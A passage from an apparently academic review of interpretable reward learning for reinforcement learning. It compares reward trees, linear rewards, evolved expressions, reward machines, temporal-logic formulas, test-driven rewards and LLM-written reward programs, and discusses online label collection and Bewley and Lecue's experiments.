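| 0 and 1 | 1 | 99.98 | 100 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 98.2 |
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 99.5 |
| 0 to 9 | 4 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.7 |

Interpolated leaves score close to the network on all three grids, and the drop in score from using hard output grows from zero to 4.4 points as the tasks get harder. Small gaps in the table deserve little weight, because the two leaf types have the same formula for soft output when the only available values are 0 and 1, yet their scores differ by more than seven points. That difference must come from the training runs or their settings.

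The Atari games are much harder. Each input is a stack of four video frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The trees again had three nodes, but this time the nodes were convolutional. Kalra and Brown compared the trees with T-REX, an earlier method that learns a neural network reward from the same preference data. They trained ten agents on each reward for 10 million steps.

Some leaves turned out to be unreachable, because a node sent practically everything one way. Frosst and Hinton had met the same problem: once a node is that lopsided, its slope is nearly zero and training cannot easily rescue it. Their remedy, which Kalra and Brown borrowed, is a penalty on uneven routing. If a is the average share of inputs that a node sends left, the penalty is

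−λ(0.5 log a + 0.5 log(1 − a))

The penalty is lowest when a is one half, at 0.69λ, and rises to 1.52λ when a is 0.95. The strength λ halves with each level of depth.

The table gives the agents' game scores. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few very high-scoring runs cannot dominate it.

| Game and measure | Soft | Hard | Soft, with penalty | Hard, with penalty | T-REX network |
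|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, mean | 20.2 | 50.0 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Breakout, interquartile mean | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, mean | 237.2 | 189.4 | 39.9 | 107.6 | 323.1 |
| Beam Rider, interquartile mean | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

The best tree's interquartile mean score was 60% of the network's on Breakout and 37% on Beam Rider. The penalty helped the soft tree on Breakout but hurt it badly on Beam Rider. This may be because important moments in a shooting game are rare, so a node that detects them should send most inputs down one branch.

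Kalra and Brown conclude that there is a trade-off between a dense reward, which responds to small changes in the situation and helps an agent learn, and a simple reward with a few distinct values, which is easier to read. They suspect that hard output gave the Atari agents too sparse a signal. The best tree in each game used soft output, which fits this view. But on Breakout without the penalty, hard output did slightly better, and every tree's results had a standard deviation larger than the mean. Soft output alone also did not bring the trees up to the network's performance. Three nodes may be too few for these games, and the experiment does not show whether that or sparseness was the cause.

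### Soft trees beside threshold trees

Kalra and Brown did not train a threshold tree on their tasks, nor did Bewley and colleagues try a soft tree on theirs, so the two kinds of tree have not been compared directly in this work. The biggest difference is the input. A threshold test needs a feature that means something by itself, such as height, and a single pixel of a video frame means almost nothing. A soft node can weigh all the pixels at once, so it needs no hand-made features.

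That flexibility makes the tree harder to read. A person can read "height below 0.2" directly, but a simple node for a 28 × 28 digit is a set of 784 weights, which has to be viewed as a picture. Kalra and Brown made these pictures by starting with a blank image, switching each pixel on and off, and recording how the branch probability changed. This worked well for the digits 0 to 3. The top node separates 1 and 2 from 0 and 3, and the two nodes below it split each pair, so every digit has its own leaf.

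It worked less well with ten digits and 15 nodes. The top node roughly separates upright strokes from curved ones, but a 2, 3 or 8 may go either way depending on the handwriting. Kalra and Brown could see trends but found it hard to say exactly how the tree sorts its inputs, and they observe that deeper trees are generally harder to read. For Atari they dropped pixel maps, sorted frames by their probability of going left, and looked at the two ends of the list. A person then has to guess what the frames at each end have in common. Even so, these inspections exposed faults in the rewards for both games, as a picture of the nodes did for CartPole.

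A soft tree avoids the greedy growth of a threshold tree because gradient descent adjusts all its tests together. However, the designer has to choose the tree's size before training, and some branches may end up unused. Kalra and Brown consider it an advantage that their tree need not be regrown at every update. But their experiments used fixed sets of trajectories, so they did not test how a soft tree behaves when new labels arrive during training.

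### Closing the gap between training and reading

Researchers who build policies as trees have worked longer on the mismatch between soft and hard versions. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converted soft policy trees into hard ones after training, and the converted trees earned up to seven times the average reward of a tree learned in one batch. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that such conversions can still lose a lot of performance. They avoid conversion by keeping their policy trees hard and single-feature throughout training, using the straight-through operator from GradTree. Their trees average about 50 nodes.

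The operator's switch between a hard test and a smooth one creates its own mismatch. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) removes this mismatch by rewriting a hard tree as an exactly equivalent neural network. For numerical outputs, such as a reward, the method first combines the predictions of several leaves, then uses fewer as training goes on until it uses only one. On tasks with a small set of possible actions, its policy trees performed as well as neural networks. But each test combines many features, so these trees are hard to read, as soft trees are.

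A simpler remedy is to sharpen the branches gradually. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, train a soft tree to decide when to repair bridges, lowering its temperature T, the inverse of β, during training. A node with w·x + b = 0.5 takes its more likely branch with probability 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1, so by the end the soft tree behaves almost like its hard version. They also penalise the size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero, and delete nodes that no longer decide anything. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) adds nodes one at a time where they are useful. With enough nodes, the resulting tree matched the original controller more closely than a full tree of the same size. Training was also steadier,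 because in a full tree a change near the top can disrupt everything below it.

The methods in these papers all learn policies, and none learns a reward from preference labels. Falling temperatures and weight penalties would be easy to add to Kalra and Brown's trees, which already have a β in their simple nodes. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for language models that doesn't use trees. The model first scores a response on concepts that people can understand, then computes the reward from those scores. To save effort, the method requests human labels for the concepts where they should be most informative.

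## Other readable forms: formulas, state machines, tests and programs

A reward tree uses only the present moment and gives every moment in a leaf the same reward. Other readable forms relax one or both of these restrictions. Most of them learn from demonstrations, the rewards a simulator already gives, or the final scores of trained agents, rather than from preference labels.

### Weighted sums of named features

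The weights of a linear reward are much easier to learn from preference labels than a tree. The order in which the return is added up does not matter, so

return = w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + ...

The Bradley-Terry probability then depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' totals. Fitting the weights becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Suppose landing A totals 10 more units of distance from the pad than landing B but uses 10 fewer units of fuel. If the labeler prefers B, that is evidence that a unit of distance should be penalized more than a unit of fuel.

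Linear rewards also appear in methods that train an agent for the worst plausible reward. Even a short list of weights is easy to misread, because each weight depends on its feature's units. For example, measuring distance in metres instead of centimetres makes the weight 100 times larger.

Walker-Run, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated robots, shows a less obvious problem. Its hand-written reward is a product of two weighted sums:

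reward = (3 × stand + upright) / 4 × (5 × move + 1) / 6

The three scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the torso's height, how vertical it is and the robot's speed. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2025) found that an agent trained on this reward kept its torso upright but not high enough, although height has three times the weight of uprightness. The weights don't show how hard each score is for the agent to raise, and the agent may have been trading height for speed. With the torso vertical, lowering "stand" from 1 to 0.9 and raising "move" from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the reward from 0.83 to 0.85.

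### Expressions found by evolution

In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) use a program to generate the combinations of features that a person has to supply for a linear reward. Their rewards are symbolic expressions built from operators such as multiplication, cosine, maximum and "equal to". The program stores each expression as a small tree whose nodes are operators rather than threshold tests.

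The only outside information is the total score the simulator reports at the end of each attempt. The program keeps two groups of neural network policies. One group evolves directly, through random changes to the networks. In the other group, each policy has its own expression and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward the expression computes. Both groups store their experience in a shared memory, from which the second group learns.

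After each round, the program ranks the policies by score and keeps the expressions whose policies did best. It makes new expressions by replacing a random part of one or swapping parts between two. The program can therefore keep an expression that makes no sense to a person, as long as it helps train a good policy.

On three of four simulated robot tasks, combining directly evolved policies with policies trained on evolved expressions clearly beat evolution alone. Policies trained only on the expressions did poorly on all four tasks, so the directly evolved policies accounted for much of the combined result. The expressions were more successful in simpler games with a few discrete actions, where they were enough to reach the top score in two of four games.

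Sheikh and colleagues limited the expressions to three layers of operators. One expression for PixelCopter, a game about steering a helicopter past blocks, has 22 operations, while the neural network method they compared it with has 5,634 parameters. They still wrote that they could not claim the expression was interpretable. It includes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next block, which has no obvious meaning in the game.

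The expression's last step takes the smaller of a tenth of the agent's action and the result of testing whether two long calculations are equal. If that test returns 1 for "equal" and 0 otherwise, as its name suggests, it will almost always return 0, and the helicopter's position will hardly ever affect the reward. An expression like this could survive because its policy learned mainly from the shared memory or carried over a lucky result from an earlier round.

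### Reward machines

Some tasks need a reward that depends on what has already happened. For example, a warehouse robot that has to collect a parcel and then deliver it should be rewarded for reaching the drop-off point only if it has already been to the pickup point. If the state contains only the robot's position, a weighted sum or a reward tree will give the same reward at the drop-off point whether or not the robot has been to the pickup point.

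A reward machine solves this with a finite-state machine, a diagram of stages connected by arrows. The machine for this task has two stages:

- In stage 1 the robot has no parcel. Reaching the pickup point moves the machine to stage 2. Reaching the drop-off point changes nothing and gives a reward of 0.
- In stage 2 the robot has the parcel. Reaching the drop-off point gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine back to stage 1.

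The agent's policy takes both the position and the current stage as input. Knowing the state machine can also speed up learning. A method called QRM keeps a separate table of estimated values for each stage and updates all the tables after every step. For example, when the robot reaches the drop-off point without a parcel, QRM also computes the reward it would have received for the same move with a parcel.

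Ordinary reward machines depend on a labelling function, a hand-written program that reports events such as "at the pickup point". Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replaced these events with conditions on the raw state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3. Their method learns the machine while the agent trains:

1. Start with a machine that has a single stage, and train the agent on it.
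2. At the end of each attempt, compare the machine's rewards with those from the simulator.
3. If they differ, save the trajectory as a counterexample.
4. Use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find a machine with as few stages as possible that reproduces every reward in every counterexample.
5. Restart training with the new machine.

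In one version, the user supplies the possible conditions. In the other, the solver chooses them from a template that gives a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state.

The main test, Office World, is a grid of 15 by 11 cells. The robot earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting one inner office, then another, and then returning to its starting point. Ordinary Q-learning did badly because it has no memory of the earlier stages. A neural network that received the last 100 states also did badly, although that should have been enough to cover the task. The agents with learned machines reached the best possible score. Their machines gave the same rewards as the true one on every trajectory that could occur, although they were not identical to it.

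In a continuous version of the office, the agents did well but not perfectly. Krug and Neider found errors of about 0.002 or less in the learned conditions they examined. Results were similar in a modified Mountain Car task, where a car has to climb the right-hand hill, return to the valley and almost stop, and then climb the left-hand hill.

The resulting diagram works as a set of instructions for the task. But the method needs a simulator that already gives the correct reward at every step, so it describes an existing reward rather than learning what a person wants. The machine must also match each observed reward exactly, which would probably cause problems if the rewards were noisy.

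Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, inferred the machine from an expert's behaviour, without observed rewards. If the expert reaches the same cell by two routes and then acts differently, the routes must have ended in different stages. Each such pair of routes rules out some machines. A solver searches for the machines that remain and for a way to group the cells into types such as "pickup" and "drop-off".

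They proved that histories are always long enough if their length is the number of cells times the square of the largest number of stages allowed, or 16 × 4² = 256 steps for a 4 × 4 grid and four stages. In practice, nine steps were enough for both of their tasks: a pickup and delivery task with a danger zone, and a patrol of four rooms in a fixed order. The solver found 12 solutions to the pickup and delivery task, and all of them were the correct machine with the stages or cell types numbered differently.

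At a depth of nine steps, the patrol task already produced about 414 million informative pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. A more selective method looks for pairs on which the remaining machines disagree, ideally with an even split, so that one answer can eliminate many of them. It reached a depth of 13 steps with fewer than 300,000 pairs and took about half as long.

This method is still far from practical for robots. Both tasks used 4 × 4 grids, and Shehab and colleagues assumed they knew the exact probability of each of the expert's actions after each history. The solver finds the stages and cell types, but a separate step, covered in earlier work, has to find the size of each reward. The solver also doesn't name the types, so a reader learns that a certain corner cell is special but has to work out that it is the pickup point.

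### Formulas about time

A temporal logic formula expresses a task as requirements with deadlines, such as "reach region A within 10 steps and never enter region U". A trajectory either satisfies the formula or violates it, but an agent learns better from a graded signal. The usual signal is the formula's robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it does not.

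Suppose the robot has to come within 1.5 units of A at some point. If its closest approach is 1.1, the robustness is 0.4, and if its closest approach is 2.0, the robustness is −0.5. A requirement that must always hold gets its lowest robustness at any moment. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two values, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) turned hand-written formulas into rewards, for example to train a robot to place toast. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) instead learned the formula from demonstrations, partly because instructors can find reward functions hard to understand and correct. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021), Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis used formulas to rank imperfect demonstrations by quality.

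A formula learned from demonstrations has to separate good behaviour from bad, but demonstrations contain only good behaviour. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) used trajectories from the policy being trained as the bad examples. One neural network, whose structure translates directly into a formula, learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the policy's. The policy, a second network, then trains to satisfy the formula. Its new trajectories are added to the bad examples, and the cycle repeats until the formula can no longer separate the two groups completely. The policy trains by gradient descent through known equations of motion rather than by trial and error, using the gradient of the robustness (how strongly a trajectory satisfies the formula) with respect to each control.

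Their first test had 300 trajectories of a wheeled robot that went to A or B and then to C, always avoiding an obstacle. After four rounds, the formula was, in words:

> Come within 1.5 of the centre of A between steps 2 and 14, or within 0.86 of the centre of B between steps 4 and 12. Also come within 0.69 of the centre of C between steps 12 and 20.

The formula omits the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could separate the data without it, and that their method favours simple formulas. A readable reward should expose this kind of error, since anyone who knows about the obstacle can see that no rule mentions it.

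The remedy is also easy, because a person can add a rule to a formula by hand. Liu and colleagues did this in their second test, in which a simulated car cannot detect whether someone is crossing the road and has to infer it from another car's behavior. The learned formula roughly means "keep moving if the other car keeps moving, and stop if it slows down". The researchers added a speed limit of 10, later lowered it to 4 and retrained the policy. The car kept to the lower limit, even though the expert had driven faster in the demonstrations.

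Preference labels can also adjust a formula. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) starts from a hand-written formula and learns a positive weight for each requirement and each moment. A trajectory's score is positive if it satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Positive weights cannot change that sign, so a violating trajectory always scores below a satisfying one. If the formula includes the safety rules, labels cannot make the learned score favour an unsafe trajectory over a safe one. Reward trees and linear rewards do not have this guarantee.

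A solver chooses the weights that put as many labelled pairs as possible in the right order, which is equivalent to minimising the 0-1 loss. The search is hard because the weights multiply the robustness values, so Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms to turn the products into sums that standard solvers can handle. In a simulated navigation task with only five labelled pairs, reversing one label changed the robot's route. A planner computed the routes from the formula, so this experiment does not show how a reinforcement learning agent would respond to such a score.

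Raising a requirement's weight can make it matter less to the score, although Karagulle and colleagues treat the weights as measures of importance. When requirements are joined by "and", the score is the lowest weighted robustness value. Suppose a trajectory satisfies two requirements, with robustness 2 and 3 and equal weights of 1. The score is 2 and comes from the first requirement. Doubling the first weight changes the weighted values to 4 and 3, so the score becomes 3 and comes from the second requirement.

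The ranking of the weights can also depend heavily on the data. When Karagulle and colleagues used the same method to predict Formula 1 results, starting position ranked as the most important factor. After they included cars that did not start or finish, lap times ranked first and starting position fell to third.

### Tests in place of a reward

Writing a temporal-logic formula requires knowing the logic. Test-driven reinforcement learning instead uses a set of tests, a form more familiar to programmers, and each test checks one aspect of a whole trajectory. Yu and colleagues use pass-fail tests, which set requirements, and indicative tests, which give a number that shows progress. In Walker-Run, the pass-fail tests check that the cosine of the torso's angle is at least 0.9, its height is above 1.2 and its speed reaches 8.

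The designer does not have to choose weights, because a fixed procedure compares any two trajectories:

1. If both pass all the tests, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the procedure compares them on the hardest test first, meaning the one that past trajectories have passed least often.
4. If they still tie, it compares the indicative tests, starting with the one on which the agent has made the least progress.

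A run that is upright and tall but slow therefore beats a run that is only fast, however fast it is. If two runs pass every test, neither ranks higher for doing better on one measure. This fits goals such as "arrive on time and drive safely", where people want a good enough result on every count.

The test-based comparisons then serve as preference labels. A neural network learns to predict a return from the indicative results, using the Bradley-Terry loss. A second network learns a reward for each step so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to that return. The agent trains on these step rewards. Learning them directly, without the intermediate return, made training unstable.

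The agents matched or beat agents trained on the Control Suite's own rewards in several tasks but learned more slowly at first. With a different training algorithm, PPO, they fell well short on some tasks. In Walker-Run, the test-driven agent met all three requirements, including the height requirement that the agent trained on the standard reward missed. It was less steady on all three measures, probably because the tests evaluate whole trajectories rather than individual moments.

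In this approach, a reader can check the tests but not the reward the agent optimises, which is a neural network and, like any other learned reward, may have picked up coincidences. The tests are a partial safeguard, since anyone can run them on the finished agent and see which requirements it fails.

### Programs written by language models

A reward can also be an ordinary computer program. Eureka, a 2023 system, had the language model GPT-4 write many candidate reward functions, trained an agent on each and used the results to write better ones. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts' reward design in 83% of 29 simulated environments, including one in which a robot hand spins a pen. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Text2Reward, which also revises its programs in response to human feedback, matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks.

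The method resembles the evolution of symbolic expressions, since both select candidates by the agents' performance. But a language model proposes changes that partly reflect the task, while Sheikh and colleagues' program changed operators at random. Both approaches take a lot of computation because each candidate needs its own training run.

Eureka builds only on the best program of each batch, which can lead to a dead end. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more out of each run by keeping all the programs in a search tree, together with their scores and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. When choosing which program to build on next, it favours those that scored well or led to others that did, as well as those it has seldom built on. Early on, it also gives some weight to the language model's estimate of which programs are promising, because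 on hard tasks the first candidates may all score close to zero.

The language model then writes a new program by changing the structure of an existing reward, adjusting its weights, borrowing parts from high-scoring programs, reasoning from the history of earlier revisions, or trying something deliberately different. On 17 tasks that included walking and using robot hands to handle objects, RF-Agent outperformed earlier methods that use language models to write rewards.

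Gao and colleagues call such programs interpretable and say that rewards learned from preferences are not, but this overlooks reward trees. Programs do have some advantages for a reader, since their variables have names and comments can explain them. For example, the prompt in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the language model commented variables for the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. It defines success as the object being within 0.07 of its target. A person who knows some Python can follow a line like that.

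The explanations can be wrong, so a reader who trusts them may misunderstand the reward. RF-Agent prompts the language model to describe its design before writing the code. If the code crashes, the model repairs it, and the repaired version may no longer match the description. Gao and colleagues warn that the two can also disagree without any repair, and they added a step to make them match.

A program with three or four named terms is about as readable as a weighted sum, but with dozens of terms, conditions and exponentials, a person may understand every line and still not know which term dominates in a typical attempt. RF-Agent's record of how each part changes during training would help, but the system collects it for the language model. RF-Agent also chooses programs by how well the agents perform and by the language model's predictions, so nothing in the search favours a short or clear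 program, whereas reward trees have an explicit penalty for size.

### The forms side by side

Researchers have tried these forms on different tasks and with different data, so the table compares their properties and not their performance.

| Form | What the learning uses | What a reader sees | Can depend on earlier events | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Preference labels | One weight per feature | Only through a special feature | Someone has to design the combinations of features |
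| Evolved expression | Total score of each attempt | A short formula | Only through a special feature | Short formulas can still be meaningless |
| Threshold tree | Preference labels | Tests and the reward of each leaf | Only through a special feature | Coarse rewards, and large trees are hard to read |
| Soft tree | Preference labels | Weights or pictures for each branch | Only through a special feature | Blended rewards have long explanations |
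| Reward machine | The simulator's rewards or an expert's action probabilities | Stages and the events that connect them | Yes | Needs exact data, and tests so far are small |
| Temporal-logic formula | Demonstrations or preference labels | Requirements with deadlines | Yes | Learned formulas can omit rules, and written ones need an expert |
| Tests | Trajectories ranked by hand-written tests | The requirements | Yes | The agent optimises a neural network |
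| Program | A task description and the results of training runs | Code with named variables | Yes, if the code keeps a record | Long code, and descriptions that may not match it |

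## Training an agent while its reward is being learned

People can only compare trajectories that an agent has already produced. In offline reward learning, people label pairs from a fixed set of trajectories, the algorithm learns a reward from the labels, and a new agent then trains on that reward. In online reward learning, the agent supplies the trajectories as it trains, so the reward and the policy change together. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tests its method both ways. It uses the offline runs to compare learning formulas because they avoid decisions such as how often to ask for labels.

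### The online loop

Bewley and Lecue run the online version in turns:

1. The agent makes ten attempts at the task and trains on the current reward tree.
2. A person or an oracle labels a batch of pairs, each of which includes at least one of the ten new trajectories.
3. The algorithm updates the tree using all the labels so far.
4. The agent carries on training with the new tree.

The first tree is a single leaf with a reward of 0, so the first ten attempts get no guidance. The label budget is used up after a preset number of attempts (100 or 200 in the oracle experiments), and the tree then stays fixed while the agent continues to train on it. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and reward refitting in parallel, with contractors labelling the clips and a neural network as the reward model.

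In both versions, the reward changes while the agent is training. Most training algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, and these estimates go out of date when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before, and rescaled the learned reward to keep its average and spread constant.

The loop can teach behaviour that nobody has written a reward for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of the researchers' time.

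Christiano and colleagues also tested training without the loop, collecting all the labels at the start. The agents did poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. This happened because an agent's occupancy, the share of time it spends in each situation and action, shifts as it improves. Labels on early behaviour therefore provide little information about the situations that a better player reaches.

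This was a hard test of offline learning, since the labels covered only a beginner's behaviour. Bewley and Lecue's offline experiments were much easier. They first trained a "pilot" agent on the true reward and recorded all its behaviour, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones. In real use there would be no true reward to train a pilot on. They call their pilots somewhat contrived, and suggest instead using agents trained to behave in as many different ways as possible.

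### Choosing which pairs to compare

Two hundred trajectories form 19,900 pairs, and a person who gives 600 labels sees about 3% of them. Bewley and Lecue favour pairs of trajectories that might turn out to be very good. For each trajectory they compute an optimistic return:

optimistic return = predicted return + 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the tree's prediction is, and it comes from the leaves. A leaf's variance is its spread (the quantity that the least-variance rule reduces) divided by the number of steps in the leaf. The variance of a trajectory's return is then

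variance = Σ (steps in leaf)² × (variance of leaf)

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the leaf for steps near the goal has a variance of 0.75/4 = 0.19, and the leaf for all other steps has a variance of 3.875/8 = 0.48.

| Trajectory | Steps near the goal | Steps elsewhere | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Optimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5.875 | 1.47 | 8.82 |
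| B | 1 | 3 | 3.625 | 2.13 | 7.89 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.78 | 8.07 |

C has the lowest predicted return, but its optimistic return is higher than B's because it spends all its time in the leaf where the evidence is more mixed. The algorithm adds the two optimistic returns in each eligible pair and shifts the totals so that the lowest is zero. It then draws pairs at random, with probability proportional to the shifted totals.

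The algorithm should learn the most from labels on uncertain trajectories. Optimism also helps to catch overestimates, because a trajectory that the tree overrates comes up for comparison more often, and a person can vote it down before the agent learns to imitate it. Finally, more of the labels distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, which helps the agent keep improving once it is mediocre.

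These are reasonable arguments, but Bewley and Lecue did not report a comparison with random choice. Other results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In their 2022 revision of the tree method, Bewley and colleagues dropped optimism, compared each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, and found this satisfactory.

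Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use randomised exploration instead of optimistic methods, which can be too hard to compute. They use experimental design to choose each batch of pairs to ask people about, and several people can label a batch at the same time.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people teach some aspects of a task better than others. Their robot asks about the features that are still unclear, and tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, the targeted questions beat a standard method of choosing pairs by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. A reward tree might suit this approach, since its tests already use named features.

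### Why later batches are larger

Labelling at a constant rate gives older trajectories more labels. Suppose a person gives three labels after each trajectory, each for a pair drawn at random from all the trajectories so far. A pair of early trajectories can be drawn from near the start, when there are few other pairs, while a pair that includes the last trajectory can be drawn only in the final round. With 200 trajectories in total, a pair completed by the 11th trajectory would receive, on average, 19 times as many labels as one completed by the 101st.

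Bewley and Lecue correct for this by giving each batch a share of the labels that matches its share of the pairs:

labels in batch = total labels × (pairs that are new in this batch) / (all pairs at the end)

The first ten trajectories form 45 pairs. The next ten add 145, because they can be paired with the first ten as well as with one another, and the last ten of 200 add 1,945. Each batch of ten gets labels in proportion to the pairs it adds, so every pair has about the same 3% chance of a label before any adjustment for optimism. With 600 labels for 19,900 pairs, the first batch gets 1 label, the second gets 4 and the twentieth gets 59.

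The early rewards therefore depend on very little evidence. In the experiment with a simulated car, Bewley and Lecue had collected only 35 of the 600 labels after 50 of the 200 attempts. About half of the labels came in the last 30% of the labelling period.

Christiano and colleagues lowered the labelling rate as training went on, roughly halving it by the time the number of steps had doubled. They wanted a decent reward from the start while keeping some labels for new situations. Kharyal and colleagues, whose method learns from ratings such as "bad" or "good", also ask for more feedback early. Combined with their way of selecting clips, this slightly improved their own method but made the rival methods they tested worse. The best schedule therefore seems to depend on how the reward is learned. Some pairs are also more useful than others, which an even spread over the pairs does not take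 into account.

### What a flat reward means for an agent

If one leaf of a reward tree covers all descents slower than 0.55, a lander gets the same reward for descending at 0.5 as at 0.1. The agent can increase its total reward only by reaching a leaf with a higher reward, getting there sooner or staying there longer.

An agent can still learn when the reward is flat within each leaf of the tree, because reinforcement learning does not need the slope of the reward function. Bewley and Lecue used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions and others estimate the future reward. The algorithm also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. Once the agent has reached a better leaf by chance, its estimates of future reward begin to rise for the states leading there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts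 as 0.90 when it is ten steps away and 0.61 when it is 50 steps away, so the estimated value increases as the agent approaches the better leaf, even while the reward stays the same.

The agent still has to find the leaf with the highest reward at least once, and a nearby leaf with a moderate reward can keep it from looking further. Once inside the best leaf, it has no reason to go deeper, so it may stop just past the boundary. An error in the position of a threshold therefore directly affects the agent's behaviour. If the best leaf starts one unit before the real goal, the agent gets the same reward for stopping one unit short as for reaching the goal.

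### Four tasks under four conditions

Bewley and Lecue tested the whole method on four simulated tasks, two from the Gym library and two that they built themselves.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps per attempt | Numbers in the state | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Swing a pole upright and keep it there | 200 | 3 | Penalties for the angle, the speed of rotation and, slightly, the force used |
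| Lunar Lander | Land gently on the pad | 300 | 8 | Change in the running score, plus or minus 100 for a landing or a crash |
| FoodLava | Leave the lava area and reach the food in the corner of a maze | 200 | 2 | +1 per step in the food area, −1 in the lava, 0 elsewhere |
| RoboCar | Drive around four obstacles to a randomly placed goal | 200 | 9 | Penalties for distance and for touching obstacles, +1 per step close to the goal |

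The experiments covered four conditions, with rewards trained either offline or online and labels from either an oracle or people. The oracle gave 600 labels per task, which would take a person an hour at about ten labels a minute.

The offline human labels came from a one-week internet survey of 62 people, including computer scientists, engineers and acquaintances with no relevant expertise. Each person compared ten pairs of trajectories per task, giving 620 labels per task. Each pair was shown as two looping videos side by side, and people rated it from 0 (strongly prefer the left video) to 10 (strongly prefer the right one). The program converted each rating into a probability that the left trajectory was better, from 0.9 for a rating of 0 to 0.1 for a rating of 10, with a 5 counting as a tie. Because the tree could not be updated while so many people were answering, the survey drew its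 pairs at random instead of choosing them optimistically.

One of the two authors provided all the online human labels. Labelling took so much work that they tried only two tasks.

| Task | Offline, oracle | Offline, 62 people | Online, oracle | Online, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | As good as the pilot | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Slightly above the offline oracle result | Not tried |
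| Lunar Lander | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Slightly below the offline oracle result | First run crashed, second almost matched the pilot |
| FoodLava | Slightly below the pilot | Failed: the agent did not go on to the food | Slightly above the offline oracle result | First run sometimes stopped short, second almost matched the pilot |
| RoboCar | As good as the pilot | Failed: the agent sometimes ignored the goal | Slightly below the offline oracle result | Not tried |

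Training with an oracle worked on all four tasks, both offline and online. The agents' learned return rose and levelled off in every condition, so the flat rewards did not stop them from learning. Where agents failed, they had learned the wrong thing. In RoboCar, the survey labels produced a reward with several misleading tests, another case of causal confusion.

The survey participants also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the ranking predicted which tasks would succeed. In Pendulum, where Bewley and Lecue checked the ratings against the true reward, people at every level of expertise mostly preferred the better trajectory, and those with reinforcement learning experience were somewhat more consistent.

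The trees stayed small. When learned online, they tended to grow quickly to a maximum size and then settle slightly below it. In the RoboCar run that Bewley and Lecue examined, the tree had 17 leaves after 50 attempts and 14 after 200.

The oracle results are decent evidence that an hour's worth of labels can produce a short, readable reward that trains an agent almost as well as the true one, at least when the state consists of two to nine meaningful numbers. Bewley and Lecue did not train a neural network reward for comparison, so the results do not show how much performance is lost by using a tree instead. FoodLava is an unusually easy case for a tree, since its true reward can be written exactly as a tree with three tests and four leaves. Bewley and Lecue also chose the penalty for tree size because it worked well on these four tasks, which may make the results look a little better than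 they should.

The evidence from people is more limited. In each offline condition, five agents trained on the same learned reward, so the variation between them reflects only randomness in agent training. Another 62 people, or another random draw of pairs, could have produced a different tree and perhaps a different set of successes. The scoring also assumes that people want what the default reward measures, which was apparently roughly true in Lunar Lander and Pendulum. If the participants had preferred a more cautious landing, an agent that landed that way would have scored lower.

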